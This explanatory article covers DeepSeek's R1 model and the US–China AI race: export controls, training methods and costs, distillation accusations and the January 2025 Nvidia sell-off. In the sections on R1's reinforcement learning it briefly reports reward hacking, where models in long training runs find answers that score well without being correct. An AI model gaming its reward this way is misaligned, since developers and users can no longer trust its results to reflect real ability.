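# The DeepSeek shock and the US–China AI race, 2025–2026

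## Chips, open models and talk of an AI race before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a free AI model that came close to the best American ones on tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January US technology shares fell sharply, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more value than any other company.

DeepSeek was little known outside its field. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had started it in July 2023, and the fund paid for its research. R1 came as a surprise because most investors and officials thought the best AI needed vast numbers of Nvidia's chips and American trade rules kept China from getting them. Many people in Washington had also come to see AI as a race against China, in which a lead was very valuable and might be impossible to regain once lost.

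### Models, weights and reasoning

R1 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what text it produces in response to its input. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), this takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

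Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, but the chips must do new calculations for each word of an answer. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference as long as people use the model, so a popular product can need more chips to run than it took to train.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the files containing their main models' weights to themselves. Such models are called closed. Customers send questions to the company's computers and receive answers, which lets the company charge for the service, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though usually not the data used to train it, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released. Before R1, the best-known open-weight family was Llama, from the American company Meta, and the Chinese company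 Alibaba had a rival in Qwen. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use.

R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach to the public in September 2024 with its o1 model. Developers train such models partly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforcing the successful attempts. The extra steps improve answers on hard problems but make them longer, which shifts some of the cost from training to inference.

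### Nvidia's chips and the American controls

Nearly all the arithmetic in training and inference consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the individual multiplications are independent of one another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for video games, can therefore do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. A big training run spreads the work over many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters, as does how quickly each chip can access its memory. Nvidia sells both the chips and the links. It has also spent almost two decades building CUDA, the software that most AI programs rely on, and developers who switch to another maker's chips have to rework a lot of code. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips.

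The United States uses export controls to keep such chips from China. These rules ban the sale abroad of listed goods and technology or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which US goods may be shipped only with a licence. The Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei has been on it since 2019.

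Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the much faster H100 in 2022. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for selling China chips of this class and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the two chips with slower links between chips, which it could still sell to Chinese customers. On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the rule to cover these too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far less arithmetic per second than the H100 but has plenty of fast memory. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and Blackwell, the next generation, reached customers in other countries during 2024, but the controls barred their sale to China.

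DeepSeek's parent had bought early. High-Flyer reportedly held 10,000 A100s before the first of these rules took effect.

### From industrial policy to a race for superintelligence

The controls reflect the race narrative, the wider view that AI development is a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. American writers on the subject have long started from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 20 July 2017. Its best-known line, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets the aim of "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

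Much of the plan reads as industrial policy. It sets turnover targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, and calls for AI to be used in factories, hospitals, cities and national defence. It also adopts open-source sharing as a principle and promises laws and ethical norms for AI. The State Council acknowledged weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Like Americans, the Chinese government saw AI as a rivalry between countries. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and ties it to national security throughout.

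The fullest official American answer came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials created by Congress. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they called "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. They also called it a competition of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. At the meeting where the commission took up the report, Work said that winning would need the White House, the Cabinet and both parties in Congress (Defense One, 2021).

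Schmidt and Work mostly wanted money and people: $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, and a new academy to train technologists for the government. They were especially worried that most cutting-edge chips came from a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water. In their letter, winning meant leading in a whole range of technologies for years to come, not making a single decisive invention.

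Many AI researchers use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence to mean one that far exceeds them. On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, published "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript in which he expected AGI as early as 2027. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "the United States must win."

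Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence would amount to billions of tireless scientists, who could compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 dead on its own side. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and a lead of months could be enough if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

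He also thought that China could compete. It could make chips of the same manufacturing generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse on performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, which would matter for the largest data centres. He also judged security at American laboratories to be very poor, so China could steal what it lacked.

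Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that would leave time to make superintelligence safe. He thought this might require slowing down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months, which only a country well ahead could do. A two-year lead would allow such a pause, but a two-month lead would not. He dismissed a treaty with China as "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too quickly. The race narrative is therefore not in itself a reason to reject safety rules, and can equally support using part of a lead for safety, provided that the lead exists.

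The race narrative depends on several assumptions, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out as the "dominance doctrine". AI must become able to do AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. That advantage must carry over into weapons good enough for a country to disable a rival, including its nuclear forces, with little loss to itself. And the people who build the superintelligence must be able to control it. Someone who rejects this last assumption expects disaster whichever country builds it first. Someone who expects AI to take over a great many jobs without overturning military power sees an important economic competition, but no point at which one country has won. In the legal magazine Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) made a similar objection to "Situational Awareness", arguing that its claims about how near AGI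 is rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, sent Congress its annual report. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. It also wanted BIS to have more experts and enforcement agents, so the plan was to hold China back while speeding America up. All 12 members voted for the report.

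The evidence for an AGI race in particular was weak. In its key findings on emerging technology, the commission described Chinese work on AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems and decision-making, but it mentioned no Chinese programme to build AGI.

### China in the fight over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. As the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off the models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

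Opponents brought up China early, and the race narrative turned into what can be called the China argument, the claim that a proposed safety rule should be rejected because it would help China overtake the United States. In a 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, citing one newspaper article. The firm argued that this made it the worst time to burden the industry, and warned that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China.

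OpenAI (2024) made a different argument about China in its letter to Wiener of 21 August. It said that it favoured regulation by the federal government rather than the states, and argued that a federal framework would help the country keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China" (quoted by NDTV in *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*).

In a reply copied on the Longterm Wiki, Wiener said that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer would gain nothing by moving away. He added that large laboratories would only have to do the safety testing they had already promised. His reply addresses the threat to leave well, but it is weaker against the worry that testing and paperwork would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. Neither side estimated how long the delay would be.

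China was one objection among many, and probably not the main one. Andreessen Horowitz organised its letter under seven headings, on matters such as start-ups, criminal penalties, vague wording and open-source models, and none mentions China. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, criticised the shutdown requirement because she expected it to deter people from building on open models and to hurt universities most. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, listed her among the critics, along with former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

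California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

### How far behind China seemed

Andreessen Horowitz's view that China was "rapidly catching up" was among the more anxious in 2024. Aschenbrenner, who took China more seriously than most, thought its language models were "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs". His example was Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose design he said was nearly the same as that of Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. He was warning about what China might do later, and arguing against people who believed that the chip controls had already settled the race.

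In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the United States "currently leads the world in developing robust AI models" and was also ahead in advanced chips and total computing power, while China was having "mixed success". But the commission also said the gap between the two countries' leading models was shrinking fast, in a passage that InformationWeek quoted in *The New Cold War*. The usual view in late 2024, then, was that China was behind but gaining, and that its shortage of chips was the main reason to expect it to stay behind.

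The commission had finalized the text of its report on 11 October. It sent the report to Congress on 19 November, and the next day DeepSeek opened a preview of R1 to users of its chat service. In December the company published the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1.

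## How DeepSeek built R1, what it cost and the charge of copying

DeepSeek built R1 by first training V3, a general-purpose language model, and then teaching it to reason, which took far less computing power. The low training cost that made headlines in January 2025 was for V3. R1's contribution was a published method for turning such a model into a reasoning model.

### V3 and its savings

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps produce every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. V3's router picks 8 experts out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, about one in 18, are active for each token. This gives V3 the capacity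 of a very large model with roughly the computation of a much smaller one. DeepSeek did not invent the design, since the French company Mistral had released an open-weight model of this kind in late 2023, with 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters active.

Such models can go wrong when the router sends most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Earlier developers usually added a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek instead adjusted the router directly. After each training step, it slightly lowered overloaded experts' chances of being chosen and raised those of underused ones.

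Choosing a few experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. A language model also needs memory for a set of numbers about each earlier token, which it uses to produce the next one, and in a long conversation this store grows very large. V3 shrinks the store by keeping a much shorter, compressed list for each token and computing what it needs from that. DeepSeek had already used this technique, called multi-head latent attention, in its previous model, V2.

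DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and are faster to multiply. This risks larger rounding errors, but DeepSeek said it was the first to show that the method worked on an extremely large model. Finally, DeepSeek reduced the time lost to the slower links between the H800 chips used to train V3. It scheduled the work so that chips exchanged one set of results while calculating the next, which avoided most of the delay.

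### Teaching a model to reason with checkable answers

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a model on worked solutions, which it learns to imitate. DeepSeek skipped this step when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers suspected that human examples would limit the methods a model could discover. They took the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text, gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before the answer.

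A program then scored each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning in the right place, but not for the quality of that reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score answers here, because in a long training run the model tends to find answers that score well without being right, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

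To turn the scores into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer with the rest of the group. If n answers earn the rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three somewhat less likely. With two right answers out of four, the advantages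 would be +1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the group contains nothing to learn from, so the useful questions are those that the model gets right only some of the time.

Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

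The standard method before GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second model would need. But developers often have to generate far more answers per question, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek generated 16. The company compared the two methods on a smaller model in the supplement to the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it was cheaper and easier to run.

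Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, though no one had asked for this, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged from the right incentives, but its appendix suggests that reinforcement learning built on what the base model could already do. V3's training text had included a great deal of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, so the model could sometimes produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the ones that worked.

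### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes in order.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. This made it much better at following instructions, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek then applied the kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language, and the AIME score rose to 74.0%. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy, which DeepSeek accepted to make the output more readable.

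In the third stage, the model wrote many answers and DeepSeek kept the good ones. It added examples of writing and other everyday tasks, then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples in total. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning. Programs still checked the mathematics and code, while neural networks scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the neural networks' scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

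The final stage raised the AIME score by less than two points, to 79.8%. It mainly made the answers more appealing. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a rival's, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. R1 was more readable than R1-Zero but less accurate on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5% to R1-Zero's 75.8%.

R1's main rival was OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam and o1 scored 79.2%, which is a tie because the exam has only 30 problems. R1 was also slightly ahead on MATH-500, another mathematics test, by 97.3% to 96.4%. In programming contests on Codeforces, R1 did better than 96.3% of human competitors and o1 did better than 96.6%. o1 led clearly on GPQA Diamond, with 75.7%. Newer models have long since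 passed both.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. For small models, this was cheaper and worked better than large-scale reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, compared with 47.0% after its own reinforcement learning.

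### What the $5.6 million covered

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million H800 GPU hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text that V3 could handle, and 5,000 for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. It then multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

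The hours fit the other details in the report. With 2,048 chips, DeepSeek needed 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days for all 14.8 trillion. But the $2 hourly rate is an assumption, and DeepSeek described the chips as its own cluster, so the $5.6 million is best read as an estimate of the computing's value, not an amount anyone paid.

The main omission, which DeepSeek disclosed in its report, is the cost of earlier research and trial experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". This can be a large part of the cost of a new model, since developers try many designs that they never use. The calculation also has no line for salaries, data collection, or running the finished model for customers. Part of V3's later training used outputs from an early R1-series model, whose development cost is not listed separately either.

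The $5.6 million also left out R1 itself, although many people in January 2025 took it to be R1's price, and investors reacted to it as such. DeepSeek gave a figure for R1 only in September 2025, when the Nature version of the paper put it at $294,000 for training on 512 H800 chips, CTV News reported. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* lists about 198 hours of training for R1-Zero, 80 for R1, and 5,000 chip-hours for making the fine-tuning data. (BestHub gives 648 chips, apparently a misprint for 64 machines with 8 chips each.) On 512 chips, that is about 147,000 chip-hours in total, or roughly $294,000 at $2 an hour. Including V3, the final training runs cost about $5.9 million in computing.

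Outsiders can only estimate DeepSeek's total spending on hardware. At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost around $1.6 billion. This is compatible with the $5.6 million figure, which is based on chip-hours DeepSeek itself disclosed for V3's final run, because the larger estimate covers all the machines the company might use for research, training and customers over several years. The smaller figure is the better guide to the cost of repeating that run, while the larger one, if roughly right, is closer to the cost of becoming a company that can do it.

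American security agencies raised a different objection in September 2026, arguing that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the true cost of the data it had obtained from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If DeepSeek did learn from a rival's answers, it could have paid for them without paying for the years of work that made them good.

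### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

A developer can distil a rival's closed model without its weights by sending the rival's service a large number of questions and fine-tuning its own model on the answers. It can also have the rival's model grade the attempts of the model it is training. American companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". But the leading developers of closed models forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

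OpenAI made the first accusation soon after R1 appeared, saying it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN). On 12 February 2026 it went further and accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China (Taipei Times, 2026).

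Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had yet seen. A further report in September attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The figures appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Because the September totals cover different periods, the last column of the table shows each one as a daily average.

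| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February 2026 post | Exchanges with Claude, September 2026 report | Average per day, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | about 200,000 |
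| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | about 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

DeepSeek was the best-known name on the list in the February post but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges would be negligible in V3's main training run, which used 14.8 trillion tokens, but substantial next to the 800,000 examples in R1's third stage. R1's own small models show how much a smaller model can learn from that many examples. Anthropic did not link the exchanges to R1, so the February count does not settle the charge of copying against that model.

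The US government also took up the charge. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, named China in a memo about distillation by foreign actors, according to ASIS International. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and that DeepSeek had used such material to train V3 and R1. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling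 models*.

### Replies and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek has said little publicly about the charge of copying. Its fullest answer is in its papers, where it says it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It admits that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says it did not add such material on purpose in the last phase of that training. This account does not cover the later fine-tuning. On that point, DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its paper for Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

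China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but the complaint is about using a competitor's service against its terms and under false identities. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. That weakens their moral case but has no bearing on whether the copying happened.

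Outsiders can check only some of these claims. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from network addresses, account records and help from other companies, and in DeepSeek's case had traced accounts to particular researchers. It published totals and a description of its methods, but not the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for export controls, which it said the campaigns justified. The agencies do not sell AI models, so their agreement gives the accusations some support, but neither they nor Anthropic has measured how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

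R1's weights also do not settle whether DeepSeek copied American models. A model that phrases answers like ChatGPT may have learned to do so from a rival's service or from the open web, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that could show which. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April that DeepSeek had distilled American models to create R1, and noted that DeepSeek's paper said it used external data. But most developers use external data, so its use alone does not show that DeepSeek ran a distillation campaign.

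Outside researchers can test R1's method more easily than its training data. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the model for Nature, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, and other researchers quickly adopted its approach. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1". Because R1-Zero's scores rose so much through training with automatic checks alone, copied answers are unlikely to explain most of R1's ability to reason. They could still have given V3 a better starting point, or improved the examples that DeepSeek used to turn R1-Zero's methods into a usable product.

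## The stock market fall of 27 January 2025

Investors had little new information about DeepSeek on the day they sold. The company had published V3's training cost in December and R1 on 20 January, a week before the fall.

### The week between release and sell-off

R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, a public holiday on which American stock exchanges were closed. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank that planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Spending on that scale would mean more chip sales, and Nvidia's shares rose from $137.71 before the holiday to $147.22 on Thursday 23 January. On Friday they fell to $142.62, still above their price before R1's release.

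By Monday, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters, and it was the top free app in the American store. On Sunday, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm that had opposed SB 1047, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked the US government in 1957.

The delay most likely occurred because few fund managers read technical reports on language models, whereas anyone could try an app at the top of the charts. The weekend then gave investors two days to talk about DeepSeek without being able to trade. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) also mentions other news, including Trump's threat on Sunday to put tariffs on Colombia and an interest-rate decision due that week. But Colombia soon backed down, and the heaviest losses on Monday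 were among companies that depended on spending on AI.

The selling began in Asia. SoftBank and Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, each fell more than 8% in Tokyo, while Hong Kong's main index rose 0.7%. DeepSeek limited new registrations that day, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services.

### How much Nvidia lost

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia had about 24.49 billion shares. Its price fell 16.86% on Monday, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), which is about $24.05 off Friday's close of $142.62. The loss was therefore

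$24.05 × 24.49 billion ≈ $589 billion

This matches the headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Carew and colleagues gave $592.7 billion, which implies a closing price about 16 cents lower, or almost $4 billion across 24.49 billion shares. The news services probably took the closing price at slightly different moments. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) gave $593.7 billion, which fits the prices in that article only if the number of shares was slightly larger. Bloomberg's figure is the safest to quote because it is the lowest and agrees with the published percentage.

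Nvidia's loss of market value was the largest by any company in a single day, mainly because Nvidia was then the world's most valuable company. Its shares had fallen by a larger percentage in one day in March 2020.

The record still stood at the end of November 2026, though Nvidia came close to breaking it that month. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* reported that the company's market value fell by as much as $601 billion during the day on 12 November, but recovered most of that before the close. Gupta reported in *Nvidia stock crash* that the stock closed 14% lower on 20 November. Based on the previous day's close of $145.98 a share, that was a loss of about $490 billion in market value.

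The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1% on 27 January 2025. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) listed other companies' losses as of mid-afternoon. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, was down more than 19%, and Oracle, a cloud company and one of Stargate's main investors, was down roughly 15%. Constellation Energy had lost 20% and Vistra more than a quarter of its value; both are electricity companies whose shares had been among the best performers in America in 2024. A company that owned land in West Texas, where investors hoped data centres would be built, was down over 11%. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion.

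Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. They measure a share's beta, which is how much its price usually moves when the market moves by 1%. They multiply beta by the market's change on the day to get the expected return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

A rough calculation for Nvidia can use the beta of 2.247 given in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*, although that figure dates from November 2026. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, was down 1.7% at midday. At that beta, Nvidia would have been expected to fall by about 3.8%, so about 13 percentage points of its fall were abnormal. This is probably an underestimate, because Nvidia was a large part of the index and its fall lowered the index. The method cannot show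 which news investors were reacting to, or whether they were right.

### Why investors sold

The sellers reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model cheaply, other developers could copy its methods and would need fewer chips. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips, or have to charge less for them, and its profits would fall. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* quotes Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, who said that if DeepSeek really was a "better mousetrap", there could also be less need for new power production and large data centres. This explains why investors sold shares in electricity companies as well as chip designers.

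The first link had some support. According to published figures, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million, eleven times as many, on faster chips. Those figures measure the same kind of expense, but many investors instead compared the $5.6 million for V3's final run with American companies' total spending, including research and data centres, which made the saving look far larger.

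The next step in the argument, that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, was weaker. It assumed that developers would spend less to match existing models, when they could also spend the same amount to train better ones. It also left out inference, which takes more computing with reasoning models like R1. In a statement that day, Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and said that inference needed large numbers of its chips. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about inference is correct.

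Investors could have reason to sell without believing every step of the argument. Suppose an investor saw a one-in-three chance that DeepSeek's methods would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change. That investor would value the shares about 17% lower, which is roughly how far they fell. Nvidia's share price had been based on expectations of years of rapid growth in AI spending, so even moderate doubt about that growth could lower it substantially.

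### The Jevons argument

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the main argument against the sellers just before the selling began. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on social media, predicting that as AI became more efficient, its use would "skyrocket". The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power.

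The day after the fall, the journalist Jeremy Kahn applied the idea in the Fortune newsletter *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025) to companies that had held back from AI because it cost too much to run. If prices fell far enough, these companies could use AI for many more tasks, and total demand for computing could rise even though each task needed less. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

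Whether total demand rises depends on its price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computing needed for each task and the price per task both fall to a tenth. With a constant elasticity of ε, the number of tasks is multiplied by 10^ε. Since each task needs a tenth of the computing, total computing is multiplied by 10^(ε − 1).

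| Elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3.2 times as many | down by about 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | about 32 times as many | about 3.2 times as much |

Jevons's result therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1. No one knew the figure for AI in January 2025. Nadella and the sellers both accepted that AI was getting cheaper, but in effect disagreed about the elasticity. Demand could well be less elastic where mistakes or legal restrictions keep customers from using AI, since a lower price removes neither obstacle. Nadella also had a stake in the answer, as Microsoft was planning to spend $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year.

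Even if demand for computing grew, Nvidia might not get all the benefit. Kahn noted that its lead was greatest in chips for training and that it faced stronger competition in inference from AMD, Groq, Google and Amazon. But it could lose market share and still earn more if the market grew fast enough.

### What happened to chip sales and AI spending

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday 28 January, regaining less than half of Monday's loss. They fell again in April, when Trump announced wide-ranging tariffs, and did not pass their 24 January price until June. On 6 October 2026 they closed at a record $239.24, 68% above that price.

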